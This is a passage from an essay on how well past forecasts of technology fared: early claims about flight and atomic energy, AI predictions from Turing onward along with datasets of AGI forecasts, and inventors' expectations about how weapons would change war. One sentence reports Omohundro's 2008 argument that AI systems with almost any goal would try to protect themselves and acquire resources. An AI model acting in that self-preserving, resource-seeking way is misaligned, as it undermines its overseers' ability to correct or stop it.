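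A commenter fairly objected that Aird had only speculated and had no evidence that the story was false. Wilbur Wright also had other stories to choose from if he wanted to look good. His frustration is easy to believe, because the brothers' 1901 glider had produced far less lift than published tables had led them to expect. In the other version of the remark he said a thousand years, which is hard to take as a considered estimate.

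Another commenter complained more generally that someone who looks hard enough can find a reason not to count almost any failed prediction as serious, and that these three are probably no more flawed than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century. Aird thought this was a good point and repeated that he had called the cases less clear, not worthless. The complaint applies equally to successful predictions, which a critic could dismiss as vague or lucky.

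If Wright meant his estimate of fifty years, it might have been reasonable in August but out of date by Christmas. When he made it, he had just learned that the data he was relying on were wrong, and he didn't yet know how hard it would be to get better data. That winter the brothers built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of small model wings themselves.

Ord adds that a "staggering list" of eminent scientists thought heavier-than-air flight impossible or decades away, but he doesn't name any. Yudkowsky links to a list of quotations without sources. Aird searched for the first and last of them. The first appeared genuine, but he found the last only on other pages that repeated it as inspiration. Two are too few to judge the list by, but anyone who wants to use it should check the rest.

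### Who knew about the bomb before Hiroshima

Yudkowsky also points out that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima in August 1945. This surprise was different from that of Rutherford and Fermi, who had the best evidence available and may have misjudged it. The newspaper readers may never have made a forecast, and governments had spent years hiding the evidence from them.

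The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, was so secret that most of the people working on it didn't know its purpose. Harry Truman learned of it only when he became President, after nearly three months as Vice President. Still, Aird notes that the British, the Germans and the Soviets had programmes of their own, and that Soviet leaders knew about both the German and the American efforts.

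Many more people knew that such a bomb might be possible. Badash and colleagues found that newspapers and magazines discussed it openly throughout 1939. At a physics meeting in Washington that April, Niels Bohr said that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235, a rare form of the element, could in theory destroy everything for miles around a laboratory. A week later the *New York Times* reporter William Laurence wrote, with great exaggeration, that a tiny amount would blow a hole 100 miles wide. The historians conclude that no literate person in 1939 "need have been unaware that such weapons were conceivable".

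American physicists did not manage to stop publishing their results until mid-1940, so an attentive reader in 1939 could have known that a bomb might be possible and roughly what it would do to a city. Once publication stopped, secrecy kept that reader from finding out when the bomb would arrive. Even before the secrecy, most physicists who discussed a bomb in 1939 thought it would come too late for the war.

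Aird doubted that the case applies to AI, because in 2020 companies did most of the leading research and published much of it. Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the comparison depends on how open research will be when the crucial advances come, and that OpenAI had already begun to publish less. He added that if progress is gradual, outsiders may still be able to predict the advances by following the trends.

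### Failures of nerve, failures of imagination and unseen routes

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke divided mistaken denials into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but can't accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, he reasons correctly from the known facts, but a vital fact is still undiscovered and he doesn't allow for that possibility.

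One of Clarke's examples of a failure of nerve is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued in the early 1900s that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could make a practical flying machine. Newcomb allowed that a new discovery might change this, so Clarke didn't accuse him of lacking imagination. Newcomb had misjudged the known materials and forces, which were already enough.

Rutherford's case is mostly a failure of imagination. He was right that bombarding nuclei with charged particles would never be a practical source of energy, but he didn't know about fission, and hardly anyone else imagined it either. Badash and colleagues point out that even the optimists expected to get atomic energy by improving known processes. Fermi's group in Rome had been firing neutrons at uranium since 1934 and must have been splitting it, but they thought they were making new elements. If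 Rutherford did say "with our present knowledge", though, he left room for a discovery, and Clarke's criticism applies only to the stronger versions of his remark.

Fermi's 1939 estimate is closer to what Clarke called a failure of nerve, since Fermi already knew about fission and Szilard drew a bolder conclusion from much the same facts. But Fermi gave a chain reaction a 10% chance, and Clarke had in mind people who wouldn't accept a possibility at all. Wright's remark looks more like ordinary discouragement. His evidence in 1901 included misleading tables, so it didn't yet suggest that he would succeed in two years.

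The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that someone who denies an invention will arrive has to be right that every way of building it will fail, including ways nobody has thought of yet, because one success is enough. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a machine. To be 99% sure that nobody will build it, a sceptic has to be about 99.9% sure that each route will fail, because 0.999¹⁰ is about 0.99. In practice, several routes often share an obstacle, so a sceptic who is right about it can rule them all out together. Rutherford had found such an obstacle for charged particles, but neutrons avoided it.

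Bohr made a similar mistake about the bomb in April 1939. He told colleagues at Princeton that it was preposterous to expect anyone to separate enough uranium-235, because that "would take the entire efforts of a country". He was nearly right about the effort, since the Manhattan Project cost two billion dollars, but the United States paid for it and used the separated uranium in the Hiroshima bomb. He also couldn't have considered plutonium, which nobody had yet discovered. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, which can be made in a reactor from the common form of uranium and then separated by chemistry.

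Fermi's case is less clear, because his 10% estimate already left some room for routes he hadn't considered. That spring he and Szilard pursued a route using uranium in water, but it turned out to be a poor one after the physicist George Placzek found a flaw in their reasoning. Szilard then calculated that graphite would work better, and the 1942 reactor used it.

Wright said that "men" would not fly, so his remark covered every inventor in the world, including many whose work he couldn't have known. He and his brother then succeeded by improving their own design, a possibility he had overlooked.

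Gwern's point is strongest against forecasts of "never" or "not for fifty years", because fifty years gives others time to find and develop new routes. It is weaker against "not in the next two years". A law of physics can also rule out every route at once, as with the limit on the efficiency of heat engines. Even if unseen routes exist, it may take years to find one that works. Szilard was right in 1933 that a chain reaction was possible, but he spent the next five years looking in the wrong elements.

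## Predictions of thinking machines from 1950 to 2014

Unlike Rutherford and Wright, who thought their inventions were further away than they were, the founders of AI research mostly expected thinking machines decades too early. Critics still quote their promises as a reason to distrust anyone who gives a date for AGI. Surveys and forecasting tournaments since 2016 have replaced both those promises and the estimates that researchers had collected by 2012.

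### Turing's two forecasts

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to work out which is which. Turing (1950) believed that in about fifty years a computer storing about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

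No computer had met Turing's standard by 2000. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that the best version of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, passed in 49.7% of games, while ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, passed in 22%. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, got 54% for GPT-4 in a controlled experiment, although each interrogator talked to only one partner. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports a later experiment that was closer to Turing's game because interrogators talked to a person and a model at once. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had been told what sort of character to play, and 36% when it hadn't. Even 36% meets Turing's standard of fooling interrogators at least 30% of the time, so his date was too early by about 25 years.

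Turing's prediction about storage was further off. Another model that passed, LLaMa-3.1-405B, has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each take up about 6,500 times the storage he predicted.

Turing said in a BBC broadcast in January 1952 that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance of passing his test with no questions barred. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* therefore calls it a myth that he expected a machine to pass his test around 2000, though he did make the 1950 forecast, which was about a weaker standard. If five or fifteen minutes of free questioning counts as "no questions barred", his 1952 forecast was too late by at least 26 years. He was more accurate about the form of the technology, since he expected a successful machine to learn from a teacher and from experience, as a child does.

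### Promises from Dartmouth to *Life* magazine

In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues wrote *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asking for ten people to spend two months of the next summer studying "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and improve themselves, and expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in a summer.

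Strictly speaking, the 1955 Dartmouth proposal made a modest promise and gave no date for a thinking machine. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, still judge it very wrong, because the tasks were all much harder than it implied. They also think an impartial observer in 1955 should have believed it. The four researchers who wrote it had a record of turning hard problems into working models. Computers already did calculations that had once required highly skilled people, and nobody yet knew that understanding an English sentence would be so much harder.

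The proposal also misjudged the obstacle, attributing slow progress mainly to researchers' inability to write good programs and less to the capacity of their machines. The IBM 701, which one of the four had helped to design, had 73,728 bits of memory. Turing's figure of a billion bits was about 13,600 times as much, and LLaMA needs far more than that.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of a talk that Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote with Allen Newell. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, another would discover and prove an important new theorem, and another would write music that critics valued. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs, or of "qualitative statements". Gigerenzer and Goldstein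 quote the end of that forecast, which required the statements to be about the characteristics of programs. Almost any theory would have counted without that requirement.

None of this had happened by 1967. The chess forecast is the easiest to check, and it came true in 1997, forty years after the talk, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The talk drew mockery at the time. *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." Someone who predicts that a thing will happen can usually ask for more time, but Simon gave a deadline, so people could see that he had missed it.

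Herbert Simon's most famous forecast was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date it to 1965, but Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for Open Philanthropy, found it in an essay from 1960. In that essay, Simon also wrote that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. Suppose a machine does ten times as much bookkeeping as a person but only twice as much gardening. An employer with few machines will use them for bookkeeping and leave the gardening to people. Simon expected people to keep rough manual work, some unstructured problem-solving and jobs that involve dealing with others face to face.

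Muehlhauser thinks this context makes it unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI at all. But the context qualifies Simon's economic forecast more than his technical one, because people can have a comparative advantage even over machines that are better at everything. The technical forecast failed in 1980, but the economic one is better regarded. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) credits the essay with foreseeing the machine-aided production and management of the late twentieth century. Simon seems to have understood some of the effects of computers but to have been badly wrong about when they would match people.

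In November 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth four, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter, Brad Darrach, made other errors in the article. He called Turing "Ronald" and described a robot named Shakey as nearly ready to roam the moon, when it could barely travel down a straight corridor. The quotation is too unreliable to count as Minsky's forecast. But Minsky himself had written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is about thirty years, that forecast failed.

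The mathematician I. J. Good, unusually, gave error bars with his forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person around 1994, give or take ten years. His central date moved from 1979 to 1994 in the 11 years between the two forecasts.

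### Dreyfus and other sceptics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. He described a cycle in which researchers had an early success, made lofty claims and then ran into unexpected difficulties. He predicted that the enthusiasm of the time would fade too, and that decent chess programs were a long way off. His reasons were that people rely on context to interpret ambiguous language and recognise objects through processes they aren't conscious of. Researchers were then trying to get similar results from explicit rules.

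Armstrong and colleagues call these points astoundingly prescient for 1965, and Muehlhauser also found that Dreyfus was largely right for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus also claimed that computers might be near the limit of what they could do. He answered "Nothing directly" when asked what could now be done towards building intelligent machines, and he put his long-term hopes in machines that weren't digital. Digital computers have since become better than any human at chess, translated most text understandably and passed for people in conversation.

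Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus by noting that Dreyfus often used "digital computer" to mean one programmed with the methods of the 1960s. On that reading, a language model that learns from examples doesn't refute him. Armstrong and colleagues think the 1965 text does set a limit on AI, and they give no weight to Dreyfus's later statements that he had never called AI impossible. Either way, he didn't foresee that researchers would find new methods for the problems he had identified, which was the same mistake Rutherford had made about atomic energy.

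Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a third member of the Dartmouth four, was more careful. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple function and groups of components worked together. This is a fair description of a neural network, the form that the technology later took. But two years later he wrote that he didn't expect spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells "within the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in neurophysiology.

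Muehlhauser accepts that many early researchers were too optimistic, especially between 1956 and 1973, but he argues that later writers exaggerate how widespread the optimism was. Besides Shannon, he cites John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs. In 1961, Minsky told Pierce he would bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked, "Will I live so long?" Muehlhauser also cites a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

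This evidence is useful but limited. Most early papers gave no forecast at all, and Muehlhauser found only one clearly sceptical AI scientist from the period, Shannon. The survey also came after several disappointments, including a 1966 report that led the American government to cancel its funding for machine translation, so it can't show what the same people had believed in 1960.

Muehlhauser's case is stronger for the 1980s, which people often remember as a second round of the same promises. Companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task such as configuring computer orders. He knew of only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three were based on trends in computing power. AI researchers themselves coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn that inflated expectations could end in disaster.

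### Counting the predictions

Famous quotations can't show what forecasters typically said. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for the arrival of human-level AI. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had gathered the predictions from the literature.

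Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to one year. He used the midpoint of a range, the median answer from a group of experts, and the year with a 50% chance when a forecaster gave one. If a forecaster gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. Some cases required judgement, since "within thirty years" could be a range or a deadline.

The predicted dates varied so much that gaps of fifty years were common, but many fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions (34%) that the paper attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 (39%) that it attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The paper concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones, and current predictions from failed ones.

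Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, 12 (22%) placed AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly from 30 years before expected death to 30 years after it, about 18% would have fallen in that range, so the result gives the law almost no support. AI Impacts (2015), a research project that edited the same data, found almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and how far ahead they placed AI.

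### The spreadsheet error

The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. It did have a column for predictions that rested on expert authority instead of a model or an argument, and exactly 62 predictions carried that label. Five people, including Good and Rodney Brooks, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error because he and Armstrong had published their data. The 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues repeats the false result, so that part is not safe to cite.

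Armstrong then counted the predictions again by the forecaster's field, separating AGI researchers from other AI researchers. AI Impacts calculated the median dates for predictions made since 2000, treating each prediction as the first year in which the forecaster thought AI was more likely than not to exist.

| Forecasters | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
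|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups differ, though the last two medians are based on only six forecasters each. The famous cluster comes mostly from AGI researchers and futurists. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it or write about it, so this doesn't mean they knew more. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, about half of the surveys gave later dates, and it estimated the overall difference at roughly a decade.

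Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the individual forecasts come from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. People in the same circle can easily influence each other's estimates, so the 95 predictions represent far fewer than 95 independent opinions.

### Case studies of five predictions

Besides Dartmouth and Dreyfus, Armstrong and colleagues examined three other well-known works in 2014, including a 1999 book in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009. The researchers split these into 172 statements, allowed two extra years for them to come true, and had nine volunteers grade them. Of 531 grades, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% "false" or "weakly false", and the volunteers couldn't classify the rest. The researchers found 42% impressive because many of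 the statements were specific. Kurzweil scored higher in reviews he commissioned, with 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. They concluded that his method, which extends trends in computing, deserves more trust than his own judgement.

The other two works gave no dates. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could imitate a Chinese speaker perfectly without understanding Chinese. No machine's behaviour could refute that argument, but his paper also suggested that programs built from labelled symbols were missing something. Researchers later moved away from such programs. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues thought he had shown that this could happen, but not that it usually would.

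"The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions" (2014) compares the 1955 Dartmouth proposal with Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI. By any reasonable standard in 1965, the computer scientists deserved more trust than Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in the field, yet he was closer to the truth. Trusting outsiders in general would still be worse, because most outsiders who contradict experts are wrong. The paper recommends less certainty from everyone. It also notes that experts tend to judge well when they get quick feedback, and someone who predicts AI twenty years ahead gets almost none.

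### Always twenty years away

Critics often say that AI has been twenty years away for as long as people have been predicting it. The record partly supports them. The six earliest predictions in the AI Impacts data all put AI closer than the collection's median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, all six would fall below the median only about one time in 64. Across the whole collection, though, when people made a prediction had little to do with how far ahead they placed AI.

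The failure of past predictions that AI was about twenty years away is a good reason to give new ones little weight, but it isn't evidence that AI will take more than another twenty years. Suppose a third of forecasters will say "about twenty years" whether AI is near or far. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of AI within twenty years should still think 20% after hearing the prediction again, because forecasters are equally likely to make it in either case.

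The absence of AI by 2010 was some evidence that it wouldn't arrive soon. Under a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of success on the next try after *n* failures and no successes is 1/(*n* + 2). Counting the three twenty-year periods from 1950 to 2010 as three failures gives a one-in-five chance for the next period. This calculation is crude. It assumes that the chance is the same in every period, and it would give a different answer for periods of another length.

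Past failures are a poor guide to later forecasts once the conditions behind those failures change. Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704 needed only more memory to match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser cites a comparison in which a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times faster than the 704. Similarly, Turing's forecast failed in 2000, but that was little guide to what would be possible in 2023, because by then researchers had far larger computers and programs that learned from enormous amounts of text.

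Forecasters can misuse the argument that earlier failures no longer count because something has changed, since something always has. A change matters only if it removes a cause of those failures. Investors in the 1980s could point to much cheaper computers and to expert systems that earned money, but Minsky and another AI researcher, Roger Schank, objected that these systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that had become affordable. Dreyfus had listed several causes of failure in 1965, including ambiguity and context. Unlike a program that could cope with both, a cheaper computer running the old methods was not a good reason to discount the failures of the 1960s.

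## Inventors and prophets who misjudged what new weapons would do to war

The toolmaker in the analogy fails to foresee modern warfare, which is a use of tools rather than a tool. Most of the forecasts so far have been about whether and when a machine would work. Predicting its effects on the world may be harder. In *Futurism's Track Record*, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that past futurists were fairly accurate about technical feasibility, though often too optimistic about dates, but showed little ability to predict long-term social consequences. He called this an impression from tracking down old predictions and reading histories of invention, and said a systematic survey would be nice but expensive. His method was also a little generous on feasibility. If nobody yet knew whether a technology could work, he went by whether informed opinion had moved towards thinking it could, so Turing could score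 better than Dreyfus on AGI before anyone had built it.

Weapons are a hard test of his impression, because some of the people who misjudged their effects had invented them.

### Gatling, Nobel and Orville Wright

Richard Gatling patented a hand-cranked, six-barreled machine gun in November 1862, during the American Civil War. American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* quotes an 1877 letter in which he explained his motives. He had watched soldiers leave Indianapolis and come back wounded, sick or dead, and most of the dead had died of disease. He thought a gun that let one man "do as much battle duty as a hundred" would largely "supersede the necessity of large armies", so fewer men would be exposed to battle and sickness. He wrote this 15 years after the patent, when he had guns to sell, so the letter is only moderately good evidence of what he expected in 1862.

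His reasoning fails even if the gun does everything he claimed. An army of 100,000 could send 99,000 men home, give guns to the other 1,000 and fight as well as before. But if the enemy keeps 100,000 men and buys a gun for each of them, the small army faces a hundred times its firepower. Neither side can safely shrink its army, and European armies grew.

Buyers also found uses for the Gatling other than sparing soldiers. In 1879 a single British Gatling killed 473 Zulus in a few minutes. In August 1877, the year of Gatling's humane letter, his company offered guns to the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad after a strike led to riots. According to the sales letter, which the blog Harry's Place reproduces, one Gatling "can clear a street or track, and keep it clear".

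Alfred Nobel, who grew rich from dynamite, told the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses. He thought civilised nations would probably recoil in horror and disband their troops once two armies could annihilate each other in a second. Evan Andrews, writing for History.com, dates the remark to a letter of 1890, but Suttner remembered Nobel saying it in Zurich in 1892.

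Dynamite never came close to meeting the condition in Nobel's forecast, but hydrogen bombs on long-range missiles more or less met it. States that have them have so far avoided all-out war with each other, which partly supports his forecast, but they have kept their armies, and we can't tell from a single run of history how much of the peace is due to the bombs. Nobel also saw another way to end war. In January 1893 he wrote to Suttner that wars would become impossible if all states agreed to turn on whichever of them attacked first. Suttner, as Peter van den Dungen points out, expected new inventions to bring mass slaughter, which they did.

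Orville Wright's belief is the best documented of the three. Smithsonian Education's *Flight's Future* reprints his letter of 21 June 1917 to C. M. Hitchcock. He wrote that he and Wilbur had expected the aeroplane to "make further wars practically impossible". They thought scouts in the air would see every army move, so nobody could win by surprise, and no country would attack another of equal size if it could win only by wearing its enemy out. The French Peace Society had given the brothers medals because it shared this expectation.

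This was also written from memory, in the third year of the First World War, but a letter from January 1905 confirms part of it. In the letter, which Air & Space Forces Magazine reproduces, the brothers told their congressman that their machine could be useful for "scouting and carrying messages in time of war".

Orville was right about the scouting but misjudged governments. By 1917 he blamed the scouting for the deadlock, since each side knew exactly what the other was doing. That April, according to HistoryNet, he told *Harper's* that governments "would never have entered upon the war" if they had foreseen the deadlock. That may be true, but a weapon can deter only people who foresee its effect, and in 1914 few did.

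Ten days after the Hitchcock letter, the *New York Times* published Earl Findley's (1917) article *Orville Wright Says 10,000 Aeroplanes Would Win the War Within Ten Weeks*. This claim is compatible with the one in the letter, because a huge air force might break a deadlock between equal ones. But if 10,000 aeroplanes can win a war in ten weeks, every government has a reason to build them and perhaps to attack before its rivals catch up. By 1946 Orville was less hopeful about ending war. In a letter quoted by Mayday Magazine, he wrote, "I now wonder whether the aeroplane and the atomic bomb can do it".

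### Bloch's war of entrenchments

Jan Bloch (also known as Jean de Bloch or Ivan Bloch), a banker and railway financier from Russian-ruled Poland, published a six-volume study of future war in 1898. The last volume appeared in English as *The Future of War in Its Technical, Economic and Political Relations*, with a long conversation between Bloch and the journalist W. T. Stead.

Bloch started from what the new rifles could do. A soldier could fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870 and kill at more than a mile, and with smokeless powder, firing no longer gave away his position. By one estimate Bloch used, 100 men in a trench could put 336 of 400 attackers out of action while they crossed the last 300 yards, leaving 64 to fight the 100 defenders. He thought attackers would need to outnumber defenders by about eight to one to succeed.

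Bloch concluded that everyone in the next great war would dig in and that a soldier would need his spade as much as his rifle. The first attacks would end in terrible slaughter. Armies of millions would then face each other in a stalemate, while the expense and the loss of trade brought famine, bankruptcy and "the break-up of the whole social organisation". Much of this happened on the Western Front from the autumn of 1914. The British strategist J. F. C. Fuller, quoted in History Today's *The Man Who Predicted the Great War*, called Bloch's picture of the modern battle exact.

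Bloch got some of the details wrong. He expected rifles to shrink to a calibre of 3 millimetres, so that a soldier could carry 575 cartridges, but the armies of 1914 used rifles of more than twice that calibre. History Today adds that he underestimated the machine gun and didn't foresee heavy artillery firing at targets its crews couldn't see. He also thought that one or two massacres would stop generals from trying to reach the enemy's lines, but they kept attacking for four years.

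By 1918 both sides had learned to combine the new weapons under better command, and armies on the Western Front began to move again, as Christianity Today's *Attrition* describes. The Allies then won with a series of offensives, which Bloch had thought impossible.

Bloch's most famous claim was that war between great powers had become impossible, but he used the word in two senses. He told Stead, "There will be no war in the future". Moments later, when Stead objected that the whole argument assumed people would fight, Bloch agreed that they might, and said he meant that no state could win such a war "except at the price of suicide". The first prediction failed in August 1914. The second was closer but still wrong, because although the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman monarchies all collapsed, Britain, France and the United States won and kept their governments.

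Bloch put his case to British officers in London in June 1901. Several of them defended cavalry and artillery, and one complained of "namby-pamby so-called humanitarianism". Admiral Sir Edmund Fremantle made the better objection that heavy casualties had never stopped wars before. He said he wouldn't believe new weapons could stop them until one could destroy whole armies at once. He was right that governments would still go to war, though he knew no more than Bloch about what would happen to their soldiers.

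The British army took the danger of the last few hundred yards of an attack seriously, but treated it as a problem to solve with more artillery and better-trained infantry rather than a reason to avoid war. Japan's success with frontal attacks against Russia in 1904 and 1905 encouraged this view. The military writer Basil Liddell Hart later read the same war as evidence for Bloch, because it had also shown what machine guns, trenches and barbed wire could do.

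### Wells on tanks and atomic bombs

In December 1903, H. G. Wells published "The Land Ironclads", a story in which two armies have dug in and neither can advance. One army sends in armoured machines about 100 feet long, which crawl over the trenches on wheels fitted with feet and win the battle in a day. In *The World Set Free* (1914), the novel Szilard had in mind when he kept his chain-reaction patent secret, airmen drop atomic bombs by hand and destroy most of the world's great cities.

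Both are fiction, so they shouldn't be judged as strictly as Bloch's study. Wells also misjudged feasibility in a serious forecast. In *Anticipations* he couldn't imagine a submarine "doing anything but suffocate its crew and founder at sea", but German submarines sank thousands of merchant ships in the First World War.

| Forecast | Possible? | When? | What form? | What effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
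| Bloch's trench war (1898) | Yes; the rifles already existed | No date | Right about trenches and stalemate; missed unseen heavy guns | Right about slaughter and hunger; wrong that governments would hold back and that nobody could win |
| Wells's land ironclads (1903) | Yes | No date; tanks first fought in 1916 | Right about armour and crossing trenches; real tanks were about a third as long and ran on petrol, not steam | Too decisive; of over 400 British tanks that attacked at Amiens in August 1918, six were still fit to fight four days later |
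| Wells's atomic bombs (1914) | Yes | A war in 1956, 11 years late | Right about radioactivity and delivery by air; his bombs go on exploding for weeks | Right about ruined cities; wrong that survivors would set up a world government |

Bloch was most accurate where his conclusions followed closely from ballistics. Rifle fire has much the same effect on soldiers in the open whatever their government believes, so Bloch could work out that they would dig in. Whether governments would go to war anyway, and what generals would try next, depended on decisions that could not be predicted from a rifle's performance. Wells was similarly better at predicting the destruction of cities than the survivors' response.

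Forecasts of a weapon's effects can also be wrong because of physical details. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post gave the example of airships, which writers had expected to capture cities and sink navies. Real airships could do neither, because their frames were too fragile and wind drag made them too slow. A writer who knew only that airships were possible could not have predicted this.

### The aeroplane from 1903 to 1945

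Rodney Brooks writes that powered flight had a major effect on war within two decades and had completely transformed it within four. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Airplane Offer* (2002), the War Department treated the Wright brothers' 1905 letter as one more from a crank, and the US Army showed no official interest until 1908.

The Wrights also underestimated what aeroplanes would become. In 1909 Wilbur told a newspaper in Cairo, Illinois, that no flying machine would ever go from New York to Paris, because no known motor could run for four days without stopping. The distance is about 3,600 miles, so he was assuming a speed of less than 40 miles per hour. Charles Lindbergh made the flight in 1927 in 33 and a half hours. His engine was more reliable than Wilbur's, and his aeroplane was fast enough that the engine didn't need to run for four days.

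Wilbur added that the flying machine would be "always a special messenger, never a load-carrier". Orville still doubted large aircraft in 1917, arguing that the larger a bird is, the worse it flies. His doubt had some basis in physics. Doubling every dimension of an aeroplane makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing must carry twice the weight. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the bigger machine has to fly about 1.4 times as fast. Better engines made the higher speeds possible. The American B-29 bomber of the 1940s weighed about 180 times as much as the Wrights' first aeroplane, with little more than three times the wing area, and cruised at over 200 miles per hour, compared with about 30 for theirs.

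The brothers' hopes for peace depended partly on this technical mistake. An aeroplane that can carry only an observer tends to help defenders by warning them of an attack, but one that can carry tons of explosives can itself be used to attack, as Wells had seen in 1902. Wilbur did recognize his uncertainty, saying in the same newspaper piece that the machine's eventual use was "probably what we can least predict at the present".

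Armies first used aeroplanes for scouting, as the Wrights had expected. In September 1914 Allied airmen saw the German army turn aside before it reached Paris, which helped the French and British to stop it on the Marne. But armies found ways to counter scouting. In 1915 the Germans fitted fighters with a machine gun timed to fire between the turning propeller blades, and used them to shoot down scout planes. Troops learned to hide and to move at night. At Amiens in 1918 the British used the noise of aeroplanes to cover the sound of tanks moving up for a surprise attack, which Orville thought aeroplanes had made impossible.

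Other inventions, such as the wireless set, changed what the scout could do. An observer could now tell gunners miles away where their shells were landing, which made it much easier to hit targets they couldn't see. Bloch had not foreseen this kind of artillery, and he could hardly have done so by studying guns alone.

After the First World War, air forces with similar aircraft chose different uses for them. Germany built its air force mainly to fight alongside its army, while Britain planned to rely heavily on bombing enemy cities. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that "the bomber will always get through". In 1937 British planners expected a German air offensive to kill 600,000 people in 60 days, but bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the entire Second World War.

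The historian Lawrence Freedman finds this kind of error common. According to *Mayhem through the centuries*, a Gulf News review of his history of war forecasts, forecasters often expect a surprise knockout blow and neglect what happens if it fails. The planners of 1937 had bombers and knew roughly what a bomb does to a street, but they overestimated how many people each ton of bombs would kill. Baldwin, who gave his warning before Britain had radar, assumed that fighters would rarely find the bombers in time. By 1940 radar stations could detect an approaching raid, and controllers could direct fighters to it by radio. Many bombers still got through, but the defenders shot down enough to make Germany give up large daylight raids.

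The atomic bomb that a B-29 dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 weighed about 9,700 pounds, 13 times as much as the Wrights' first aeroplane with its pilot. A forecaster in 1903 would have needed to foresee heavy bombers, uranium fission and a government's decision to use them together against a city. By the spring of 1939, newspapers had reported on both the bombers and fission, and much of the remaining uncertainty was about what governments would build and how they would be willing to use it.

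## What famous failures prove, and what scored collections of forecasts show

People retell the stories of Rutherford, Fermi, Wilbur Wright and the surprise at Hiroshima because in each one somebody was badly wrong about a technology. Experts who correctly called a machine impossible are hardly ever mentioned. This selection effect makes the four stories much weaker evidence about experts in general.

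### Four failures out of a thousand

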